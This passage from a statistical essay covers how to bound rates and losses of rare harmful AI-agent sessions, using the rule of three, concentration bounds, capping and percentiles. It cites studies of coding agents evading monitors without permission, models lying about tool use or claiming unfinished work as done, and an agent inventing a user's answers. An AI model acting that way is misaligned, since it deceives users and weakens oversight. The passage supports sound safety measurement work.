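The relative error of an estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of hits. When the expected number of hits is h, the count is typically off by about √h, which is a relative error of about 1/√h. Keeping the relative error within 10% at 95% confidence therefore requires about (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384 hits.

At a rate of 1 in 100, the operator needs about 38,000 judged sessions. At 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 38 million, which is nearly four times the day's traffic and would take more than ten years to judge at 10,000 sessions a day. If the operator only wants to know how many catastrophic sessions occurred on one day, the correction for sampling most of the population reduces the requirement to about 7.9 million of the ten million sessions.

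A loose upper bound requires far fewer sessions. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate, the operator needs about 30,000 sessions without a hit. Collecting them takes three days, and there is about a 74% chance that the sample contains no hits. If the operator pools days, the bound applies to the average rate over the period, so the rate on a single day could still exceed it.

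### A published zero

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language-model judge checked them for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. It rated a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. The rate of severe cases was 1.9% in 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% in 3,671 internal ones.

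If the internal figure represents zero cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200. At the invented service's volume, that would still allow about 8,200 severe cases a day. But the published figure is rounded, and a single case in 3,671 would also appear as 0.0%, which would raise the one-sided bound to 0.13%. Both bounds are far below the SWE-chat rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

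*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was in any report of zero events, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. Both questions apply here. Transluce's judge had to treat uncertain cases as not severe, so the bound applies to severe cases that the judge could establish from the transcript alone. Many sessions had no review process to evade. If only a tenth of the internal sessions had one, the bound for those sessions would be about 0.8%.

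Sessions may also not be independent. In SWE-chat, one user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half of the total. Suppose that the 3,671 internal sessions came from 20 people whose habits largely determined whether evasion occurred. For predictions about new users, the evidence would then be closer to zero hits in 20, which gives an upper bound of 14%.

The bound holds despite clustering when an operator samples sessions uniformly at random from a complete daily log. The chance of drawing no bad sessions then depends only on how many the log contains, even if one user produced them all. The bound applies only to that day's log, not to other users or later days.

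### Failure types that nobody has named

The rule of three applies to a single failure type defined before sampling. An audit may also need to bound the rates of failure types that nobody has thought of. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses a version of this problem by constructing finite-sample bounds on the probability of the most common category absent from the sample.

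OpenAI researchers set a simpler threshold of this kind when they tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, hypothesized that no new type of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%. They had about 700,000 conversations from after the release. The rule of three gives 0.00043% for a single named type, but two additional requirements raised the threshold:

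- They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted 95% confidence for all of them together, which left each type an error of 0.5%. This raises the bound to 0.00076%.
- They assumed that the audit would reliably find a type only if it appeared at least ten times. For a 99.5% chance of ten appearances, the expected number must be about 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

The audit found no new type, which supports the hypothesis if the audit finds everything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the method detected one fairly common behavior in hindsight. The invented service's catastrophes, at a rate of 0.001%, would fall below the threshold, since a sample of 700,000 sessions would contain about seven of them on average and have only a 17% chance of containing at least ten.

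### Forecasting rates by simulating deployment

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts with a method they call deployment simulation. They took a random sample of conversations with an older model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checked each new response for 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hate speech or lying about tool use. The share of responses with a given misbehavior was the forecast of its rate in the new model. After the release, the researchers ran the same grading on real traffic and compared the two rates.

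The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates ranged from below 1 to above 300 per 100,000, the correlation can be high even when individual forecasts are several times too high or too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a public summary, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger.

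The simulation did better than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the main hypothesis failed. The simulation was more useful where behavior changed, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. For lying about tools, the rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted 198.

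### Sampling error and simulation error

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change from the earlier rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been much closer.

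Binomial intervals can show whether sampling error could explain the miss. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, then 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three hits, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The actual rate, measured on about 700,000 conversations, has an interval of roughly 31 to 40 per 100,000. The intervals are far apart, so the simulated conversations must have differed from the real ones, and simulating more of them would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

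To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own production conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They separately measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's responses to GPT-5.2 conversations with its responses to GPT-5.4 conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their simulation used a different pipeline from production to generate responses, and they have since corrected this.

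Tools that depend on outside files or websites are harder to reproduce. In a separate test on about 120,000 internal coding-agent sessions, another language model simulated the tools. When the simulator had no extra information, a discriminator model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code repository and records of past tool calls, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

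A Clopper–Pearson bound on simulated conversations covers only sampling error. An operator could add a margin based on past misses, although no theorem guarantees that it will be large enough. For example, if 200,000 simulated conversations produce no hits, the upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000. Multiplying it by 21, the factor by which the calculator-hacking estimate missed, raises it to about 32 per 100,000. Grader errors would need a further correction.

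For very rare failures, sampling error alone is too large for a useful estimate. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the resulting bias.

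### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about one million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. For the three models in the main study, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data.

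*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behavior needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, the same 3/n as in the rule of three. Of their forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

Some of that error is due to sample size. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe self-harm responses at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so even a representative sample of 100,000 responses would contain only about four unsafe ones, with a typical error of about 50%. Using all of WildChat would reduce this error, but its conversations from 2023 would still not resemble current use. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that was incomplete.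 They reported that these errors were about 37 times as large as the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agent-related ones. Larger errors in these categories are plausible because WildChat contains few long tasks or tool calls, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Prompts whose failures never appeared

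These rates are averages over many conversations. A bound for an individual prompt is harder to obtain because a team can usually sample only a few responses to each one. If ten sampled responses to a prompt are all safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on its unsafe rate is still 26%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that the first t are all safe is (1 − p)^t, the same formula that underlies the rule of three. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the first 105 responses have a 90% chance of all being safe.

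For many prompts, the team stops sampling before any unsafe response appears and knows only that T is larger than the number of responses it drew. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such observations censored. Davidov and colleagues adapt a method from that field:

1. They train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, a number of responses that T will probably reach.
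2. For a separate set of calibration prompts, they choose how many responses to draw for each one before seeing any of its responses.
3. They check the predictions on the prompts with enough responses to test them. A prediction fails if an unsafe response appears before the predicted number, and succeeds if none does, even if the team never observes a failure.
4. They give extra weight to prompts that had a low chance of receiving enough responses, so that the tested prompts represent the whole set.
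5. They adjust the predictions, making them as high as possible while keeping the estimated failure rate at or below a target such as 10%.

The result is a lower bound on T for each new prompt, and the bound holds for about the target share of prompts. This guarantee is valid at finite sample sizes, even if the prediction model is inaccurate or one response influences the next, as in a jailbreak attempt. It requires that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and that the team not change a prompt's budget after seeing its responses.

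The guaranteed share is lower than the target by a margin that depends on the largest weight, γ, and the number of calibration prompts, m. For a probability δ that the calibration data are misleading, the margin is

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/m)

With 10,000 calibration prompts, a δ of 5% and a largest weight of 1, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points, so a target of 90% guarantees only about 85%. Raising the largest weight to 10 widens the margin to about 25 points and lowers the guarantee to about 65%. The researchers therefore limit the weights when they divide the sampling budget among prompts.

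The method can't extrapolate beyond the data. It can't certify a million safe responses if no prompt had a chance of receiving that many responses. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so the 10% of prompts whose bounds fail could include the most dangerous ones.

### How much harm each event does

A rate gives every hit the same weight. In Transluce's study, a severe case of overselling could be an agent that invented a user's answers to sixteen questions and saved them in a planning document, which was reverted after the user objected. The same rubric would count a false description of an operation that destroyed a production database as one severe case.

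If no session in the invented service can lose more than a million units, the upper bound of 2,995 catastrophic sessions means a loss of at most 3 billion units a day, or an average of about 300 per session. A sample with no catastrophic sessions provides no evidence for the million-unit limit.

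## Bounding an average or total of heavy-tailed losses

Every upper bound on an average loss depends on a number that the sample can't supply, such as the largest possible loss, the variance, or a weaker measure of how heavy the tail is. A number that restricts the tail less usually gives a wider interval, and an operator who knows no such number has no valid finite upper bound. The same is true of a day's total loss, which in the invented service is the average times ten million.

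### A known maximum loss

Suppose no session can lose more than R units. Hoeffding's bound uses only R, while an empirical Bernstein bound also uses the spread observed in the sample. The version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* holds with probability at least 1 − δ for n independent draws:

true mean ≤ x̄ + s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

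Here x̄ is the sample average and s is the sample standard deviation. When the invented service's sample for a day contains no catastrophic session, both are about 1. With R at 1,000,000 and δ at 5%, the second term is then 0.03 and the third is about 860.

About 740 of the 860 units come from uncertainty about the standard deviation. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, which requires the true standard deviation. They replace that value with the sample standard deviation, s, plus a margin in case s is too low. With 10,000 sessions and a range of a million, the margin is about 27,000, so even when s is 1, the operator can conclude only that the true standard deviation is below about 27,000. The true value here is about 3,200. The rest of the 860 comes from the range term in Bennett's inequality.

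Betting intervals can do better. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct them from an imaginary game:

1. Rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1. For each candidate mean m, a gambler starts with one unit of money.
2. Before seeing each loss x, the gambler chooses a stake λ. The loss then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − m). A positive λ is a bet that losses will exceed m, and a negative λ is a bet that they will fall below it.
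3. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.
4. The 95% confidence set contains every m at which the gambler still has less than 20 units.

Any betting strategy gives a valid interval if each stake depends only on earlier losses, but better strategies give narrower intervals. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, note that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting intervals. In simulations with light-tailed data between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's adaptive bets gave narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality or earlier empirical Bernstein bounds.

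For the invented service, the most aggressive bet reproduces the rule of three. A gambler who stakes nearly everything on losses below m multiplies the money by about 1/(1 − m) in each ordinary session. After 10,000 such sessions, the money has reached 20 units for every m above 3/10,000 of the range, so the upper bound is about 300. But a single catastrophic session would bankrupt this gambler and leave no useful bound. Halving the stakes gives an upper bound of about 600 with no catastrophe in the sample and about 740 with one.

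| Method, with a known maximum of 1,000,000 | Upper bound on the average loss, no catastrophe in the sample |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 13,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 860 |
| Rule of three times the maximum | about 300 |

The first figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, and a one-sided Hoeffding bound would be about 12,200. All three methods are valid, but even the lowest figure is 27 times the true mean. As with the bound on the rate, a better formula could lower that figure only slightly.

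### A known variance

An operator may know the standard deviation σ, or an upper limit on it, without knowing a maximum. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the error of the ordinary sample average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ/√(nδ)

This becomes very large at high confidence. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the bound by more than 200. The median-of-means estimator avoids the problem by averaging in separate blocks, so that one extreme value can spoil only one block:

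1. Choose a failure probability δ and set the number of blocks k to 8 · ln(1/δ), rounded up. For δ = 5%, k is 24.
2. Divide the n losses at random into k blocks of equal size.
3. Average the losses in each block.
4. Report the median of the k averages.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that the error is at most

σ · √(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

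with probability at least 1 − δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ/√m of the true mean, where m is the number of losses per block. The median can lie farther away only if at least half of the blocks do. Since the blocks are independent and each has at most a 25% chance of being that far off, the chance that half of them are is at most e^(−k/8), which is δ or less.

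Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of extreme values gradually. The sample average is the value y at which the differences x − y add up to zero. Olivier Catoni's method first multiplies each difference by a small constant and passes it through a function that is nearly linear for small values but grows only logarithmically for large ones. Ordinary losses therefore count almost in full, while a catastrophic loss in the invented service moves the estimate a little less than half as far as it moves the sample average. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its error is at most

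σ · √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 2 ln(1/δ)))

In the invented service σ is about 3,162, and the three methods give these results:

| Method | Error bound at 95% confidence | Error bound at 99.9999% confidence | Estimate at the 95% setting with no catastrophe in the sample | Estimate at the 95% setting with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average (Chebyshev) | ±141 | ±31,600 | 1 | 101 |
| Median-of-means | ±310 | ±665 | 1 | 1 |
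| Catoni | ±86 | ±171 | 1 | 46 |

Catoni's error bound is close to the best possible. Even if the data were normally distributed with the same σ, a 95% interval would need a half-width of 62.

Median-of-means returns about 1 on practically every day, because a catastrophic session raises only its own block's average (to about 2,400), which doesn't affect the median. The estimate is too low by 10 units, or 91% of the true mean. This error is still well within the guaranteed bound of 310. But an operator who substitutes the sample standard deviation of 1 for σ gets an interval of 1 ± 0.1, which misses the true mean and has no guarantee.

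Some estimators of the mean work without σ, but their error bounds still contain it, so computing an interval from those bounds requires σ. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, point out that median-of-means needs no knowledge of the variance, unlike Catoni's method, and that Lee and Valiant (2022) matched Catoni's leading constant without knowing the variance either. Past records could supply σ only if they contained enough catastrophes, and an operator with such records would already have a fair estimate of the average loss.

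These estimators also depend on the chosen confidence level. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that no single estimator can achieve error bounds of this form at several confidence levels for every distribution with a finite variance. A single estimator can do so if the variance is known to within a constant factor. A dashboard that shows both a 95% and a 99.9% interval may therefore need a separate point estimate for each.

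### Infinite variance and infinite mean

If the variance is infinite, an error bound can use a lower moment. Let M be the average of |X − μ|^(1+b), where μ is the true mean and b is at most 1. At b = 1, M is the variance. Lugosi and Mendelson give this error bound for median-of-means, with a slightly larger number of blocks:

8 · (12 · M^(1/b) · ln(1/δ)/n)^(b/(1+b))

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−b/(1+b)). Devroye and colleagues proved that no estimator can shrink it at a faster rate for all distributions with the same M. The number of sessions needed for a given improvement rises steeply as b falls:

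| Highest moment with a known limit | Error shrinks as | Increase in sample size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the variance) | n^(−1/2) | 4-fold |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8-fold |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64-fold |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | about 2,000-fold |

In the coding-agent trace with a tail index of about 1.2, only moments of order below 1.2 are finite. Halving the error in the average number of model requests could therefore take more than 64 times as many sessions.

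The operator needs values for both b and M. In the invented service, M is about 10,000 for b = 0.5, and the error bound is ±570 at 95% confidence. As with σ, nearly all of M comes from catastrophic sessions that the sample usually lacks.

A loss distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, as in the published fits for data breaches, has no finite mean. Median-of-means still returns a number, but there is no true mean for it to approach. The sessions in one day's log do have a finite average loss, but an operator needs a maximum loss to bound that average from a sample. To forecast future days, the operator needs to estimate a different quantity, such as a percentile or a capped average.

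### Why no interval works for every distribution

Knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help bound an average or total loss if we don't know a limit on the variance. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956, and a comparison of two services shows why.

Suppose a procedure turns 10,000 judged losses into a finite interval with at least 95% coverage for every distribution with a finite variance. We first apply it to Service A, which has only ordinary sessions. The upper end of the interval is always finite, so there is some number H, which could be 2 or a billion, that it exceeds at most 1% of the time.

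Service B is identical except that each session has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an amount L. L is more than a million times H, so Service B's mean loss is above H. The variance of its losses is huge but finite.

A sample of 10,000 sessions from Service B has a 99% chance of containing no such loss, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from Service A. The upper end of the interval is therefore at or below H, and so below Service B's true mean, with a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. The coverage for Service B is then at most 2%, which contradicts the assumption. Making the large loss rarer and larger brings the coverage as close to zero as desired.

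This argument applies to every procedure except those that sometimes return an infinite upper end. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states the equivalent result for hypothesis tests. If a test of whether the mean exceeds a threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, then it detects a true excess at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

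The central limit theorem doesn't contradict this, because the sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate depends on the distribution, and no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

### How much of the variance the sample can reveal

*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) describes the range of cases between a known variance and no knowledge at all with a single number, α, between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the tail index. Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to appear reliably in a sample of size n.

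To define it, let ξ = (X − μ)/σ, which is the distance of a loss from the true mean in standard deviations. Then α is the largest γ that satisfies

E[ξ² counted only where ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ)] ≥ γ

where E denotes the average over the distribution. The average of ξ² over all values is 1 by construction, so the left side is the share of the variance that remains after removing values above a cutoff. If moderate values contribute most of the variance, α is close to 1. If a few very rare values contribute most of it, α is close to 0.

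Hammouda and colleagues proved that the best possible interval, when σ is unknown but α has a known lower limit, has a length proportional to

σ · √(ln(1/δ)/(nα))

They call nα the effective sample size, and this section uses the term in that sense. Their interval uses median-of-means twice. It first estimates the mean, then computes the variance around that estimate in each block and takes the median of those variances. This median may be too low by a factor of about α, so the interval divides it by α. The guarantee requires nα to be at least some constant times ln(1/δ), where ln(1/δ) is about 3 at 95% confidence.

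In the invented service, ordinary sessions contribute about 101 of the 10 million units of variance. Their own spread contributes 1, and the other 100 come from their lying about 10 units below the true mean. That makes α about 0.00001. With 10,000 judged sessions, nα is about 0.1, so the operator effectively has a tenth of an observation and no guarantee.

Using the formula anyway, with the published constant of 5 and the correct α, gives an interval of about 1 ± 27, which happens to contain the true mean of 11. If each catastrophe caused a loss of 10 million units instead of one million, α would be nearly the same and most samples would look the same. The interval would therefore still be about 1 ± 27, although the true mean would be 101.

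The value of α stays near 0.00001 until the operator has judged about 300,000 sessions, then jumps to nearly 1. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe, so the threshold is the same as in the rule of three. The formula then gives a length of roughly σ · √(3/300,000), or 10 units ignoring constant factors, which is about as large as the mean.

An operator can't estimate α from the data. Hammouda and colleagues showed this with two distributions that share a normal curve as their main component and differ only in a rare one. In the harder case, the rare component lies far away and carries most of the variance, while in the easier case it sits at zero and the mean is different. The component is rare enough that a sample has about a δ chance of missing it entirely, and the two cases then look identical. For 200 observations and δ = 5%, the rare component makes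 up about 1.5% of the population, so a sample includes three observations from it on average.

An operator who wants protection against a small α must therefore accept a long interval every day, even if the service has only light-tailed losses. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) reports a similar result for data with missing values. If an interval is valid for every distribution with a variance below a known limit, the part of its length that allows for contamination can't shrink at a faster rate when the data are light-tailed.

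Hammouda and colleagues also simulated mixtures of this kind, at α values of 1, 0.25 and 0.1. They compared their interval with the standard Student-t interval and with an earlier one from Devroye and colleagues, which assumes that sample averages fall above and below the true mean with roughly similar frequency. They tuned the constants once, at α = 1, and always gave their method an assumed lower limit of 0.25.

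At α = 1, the new interval and the earlier one had similar lengths and coverage. The earlier method became less reliable at α = 0.25, and at 0.1 its coverage was far below the stated level. The Student-t interval's coverage also dropped too low as α fell. The new interval kept its coverage throughout, though with greater length. Its success at 0.1 is encouraging, but the theorem assumes α is at least 0.25, so it doesn't apply there. The smallest α simulated is also about 10,000 times that of the invented service. If α were assumed to be 0.25 for that service, the formula would give about 1 ± 0.17, which misses the true mean.

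### Lower bounds without tail assumptions

Losses that can't be negative are easier to bound from below. Unseen large losses can only raise the true mean, so a lower bound doesn't have to allow for them. The betting game shows the same asymmetry. Suppose a gambler bets a fraction t of the money on losses above m, so that each loss x multiplies the money by

1 − t + t · x/m

This factor is never negative, however large x is. If the gambler bets on losses below m instead, a large enough loss leaves the gambler in debt and the proof no longer works, so that bet needs a known maximum loss.

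If the gambler chooses t in advance and the true mean is at most m, the chance of finishing with 20 units or more is at most 5%. Picking the best t after seeing the data would normally invalidate the test. In 2003, Wang and Zhao conjectured that this game is an exception, so that one divided by the largest final amount is a valid p-value at any sample size. Zhu and Duchi proved the conjecture in 2026. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues proved it independently that year, using a different method, in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*.

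Zhu and Duchi also extended the Clopper–Pearson test from yes-or-no outcomes to any nonnegative quantity. The extended test is often stronger than the Wang–Zhao test when a few large values provide most of the evidence. For six losses of 0 and two of 5, it gives a p-value of 0.50 for the hypothesis that the mean is at most 1, while the Wang–Zhao test gives 0.94. For four losses of 2 and four of 3, the Wang–Zhao test gives the smaller p-value, 0.00077 against 0.00091. An analyst may run both tests and use the smaller p-value, although doing this is not valid for tests in general.

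To get a lower bound on the mean, the operator tests every candidate m and takes the smallest one that the test doesn't reject. In the invented service, if a day's sample contains no catastrophe, either test gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.98. If it contains one, the Wang–Zhao test gives about 2.9 and the new test about 6.1. All of these bounds are below the true mean of 11, and none required a maximum, a variance or any other assumption about the tail.

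The lower end of the normal approximation's interval falls from about 0.98 to −95 when a catastrophe enters the sample, so evidence of greater harm weakens the lower bound. *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation of a positive random variable* (Gat, 2008) calls this behavior paradoxical and gives a simple bound that avoids it. One version replaces the largest losses, a small share of the sample, with zeros and averages the result. With 10,000 sessions and 95% confidence, that share is about 1.2%, and the lower bound for the invented service is about 0.93, with or without a catastrophe in the sample.

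Gat applied the method to a disputed survey of violent deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The 47 household clusters averaged 6.4 deaths each. The normal approximation gave a 97.5% lower bound of 4.0, while two versions of Gat's assumption-free method gave 2.3 and 2.8, still far above zero.

An operator can therefore prove from a sample that a service's average loss is at least a certain amount, but can't prove that it is below a certain amount, which is what most safety claims require. Zhu and Duchi suggest using such tests to certify that average revenue exceeds a target or that average spending stays within a budget. Their test can certify the revenue claim but not the budget claim. It can show that average spending exceeded the budget, but failing to show this isn't evidence that spending stayed within it.

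### Trimming, capping, logarithms and severity scales

Analysts often transform heavy-tailed losses so that standard intervals work. These intervals can be valid and narrow, but they apply to a different quantity from the average or total of the original losses.

**Trimming** removes the largest values before averaging. If the operator of the invented service drops the top 1% of judged losses, the average of the rest is about 0.95 and stays there even if catastrophes become a thousand times more severe. Hammouda and colleagues warn that rare values may look like outliers but belong to the population, so "removing them changes the estimand", the quantity being estimated. A trimmed mean can also estimate the original mean. Lugosi and Mendelson show this for a version that sets extreme values to a cutoff instead of dropping them. Its error bound is again proportional to σ, and is about ±900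 for the invented service.

**Capping** counts every loss above c as exactly c. This creates a known range, so empirical Bernstein bounds are valid for the capped average whatever the tail looks like. A low cap makes the interval narrow but leaves out most of the harm:

| Cap c | True capped average | 95% upper bound, no catastrophe in the sample | Share of the true average loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
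| 100 | 1.001 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 87 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 860 | 100% |

Taking logarithms shrinks the largest losses most. In the invented service, the average of log₁₀(1 + loss) is about 0.26 if ordinary losses follow an exponential distribution, and catastrophic sessions contribute only 0.00006 of that. Making each catastrophe a hundred times worse adds 0.00002. Converting the average back to ordinary units gives about 0.8, far below the true mean of 11. If losses are lognormal, an exact formula recovers their mean from the average and variance of their logarithms. But the formula depends on the tail being lognormal, and even the much larger records of data breaches were not enough to distinguish a lognormal from a power law.

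**Severity scales** have a similar effect. Suppose a judge grades ordinary sessions 1 and catastrophic sessions 10, although a catastrophe in this example is a million times as bad as an ordinary session. The average grade is then 1.00009, and Hoeffding's half-width is only 0.12. If catastrophes become ten times as frequent, the true average loss rises from 11 to 101, but the average grade rises by only 0.0008. The grade would rise more, by 0.001, if one ordinary session in a thousand moved from grade 1 to grade 2.

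### Reporting a capped average with a rate

Capping is the most useful of these transformations, because the average loss splits exactly into a part below the cap and a part above it:

average loss = capped average + (share of sessions above c) × (their average excess over c)

An operator can bound the first two quantities from a sample without any assumption about the tail. With a cap of 100 fixed in advance, and a 2.5% error allowed for each bound, a day with no catastrophe in the sample supports two statements that hold together with 95% confidence:

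- The average loss, counting no session as more than 100 units, is at most 1.13.
- At most 0.037% of sessions lost more than 100 units.

This pair is more informative than any one of the transformed averages. If catastrophes became ten times as frequent, a sample of 10,000 sessions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, which the count above the cap would include. The operator must choose the cap before seeing the sample and keep it the same from day to day, because a cap set just above the largest observed loss would always give a count of zero.

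The two numbers omit the average excess, which is how far losses above the cap exceed it on average. In the invented service this is 999,900 units, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between 1 and 11. A sample without a catastrophe contains no information about the average excess, but the operator can show how the upper bound on the average loss depends on it. The bound is about 4.8 if the average excess is at most 10,000 units, about 370 if it is at most a million, and about 370,000 if it is at most a billion.

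The limit on the excess has to come from how the service works, such as the largest payment an agent can make or the data it can reach. Unlike a cap in the metric, an enforced limit reduces the losses themselves. If the invented service prevented any session from losing more than 10,000 units, the true average loss would fall from 11 to 1.1, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4 from the same 10,000 judged sessions. This works only if the limit covers every kind of harm included in the loss. A spending limit, for instance, does not limit losses from leaked data.

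## Bounding percentiles, tail averages and the worst case

An operator can bound a percentile of the losses without assuming a cap, a known variance or anything else about the tail. The bound limits how many sessions lose more than that amount, but not how much more they lose. The average loss among the worst cases depends on the size of those losses, so bounding it from above again requires a cap or a moment condition. The largest loss has no useful upper bound unless the operator supplies one.

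### Counting the sessions above a percentile

The 99th percentile of a day's losses, called the value at risk in finance, is the smallest loss that at least 99% of sessions do not exceed. A randomly drawn session has a 1% chance of exceeding it (or slightly less if sessions tie), however the losses are distributed. The number of judged sessions on either side of the percentile therefore follows a binomial distribution. The textbook section *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* uses this distribution to derive its interval.

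Of 10,000 judged sessions, about 100 should have losses above the 99th percentile, and there is a 95% chance that the number is between 81 and 120. The 95% confidence interval for the percentile therefore runs from the 121st-largest judged loss to the 81st-largest. If ordinary losses in the invented service follow an exponential distribution, this interval is typically 4.4 to 4.8, and the true value is 4.6. A catastrophe in the sample moves the other losses down one place in the ranking, which barely changes the interval.

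Order statistics are the sorted values in a sample. *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, another textbook chapter, explains that the coverage of intervals built from them does not depend on the underlying distribution.

For very high percentiles, the only candidate for an upper bound is the largest judged loss. It falls short of the p-th percentile only if all n sessions do. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, so a 95% upper bound requires (with p written as a fraction)

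n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p)

| Percentile | True value in the invented service | Judged sessions needed for a 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 4.6 | about 300 |
| 99.9th | 6.9 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99th | 9.3 | about 30,000 |
| 99.9995th | 1,000,000 | about 600,000 |

With 10,000 sessions, the largest judged loss is a valid upper bound only for percentiles up to about the 99.97th, which means that at most about 0.03% of sessions lost more than that. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) states more generally that keeping a percentile of the loss below a threshold is equivalent to limiting how often the loss exceeds that threshold.

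### Small errors in rank, large errors in loss

On a typical day, the largest judged loss in the invented service is about 10 units. The operator can then state with 95% confidence that at least 99.97% of sessions had losses of at most 10. This is true, but it allows for larger losses in up to 3,000 sessions a day, including all 100 catastrophes.

The invented service's 99.998th percentile loss is about 11.5, and its 99.9991st is 1,000,000. An error of about a thousandth of a percentage point in rank can therefore change the loss by a factor of about 87,000. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, cite a bound on the error in the percentile's value. The bound needs no tail assumption, but it contains a constant that depends on the density of losses near the percentile. Where few sessions have losses near the percentile, the constant is small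 and the possible error is large, and the invented service has no sessions between its ordinary and catastrophic losses.

A percentile is therefore a reasonable metric for a harm that affects many sessions, such as slow responses or mild rudeness. For harm concentrated in one session in 100,000, the 99th percentile would stay at 4.6 whether or not the catastrophes happened.

### Bounding every percentile at once

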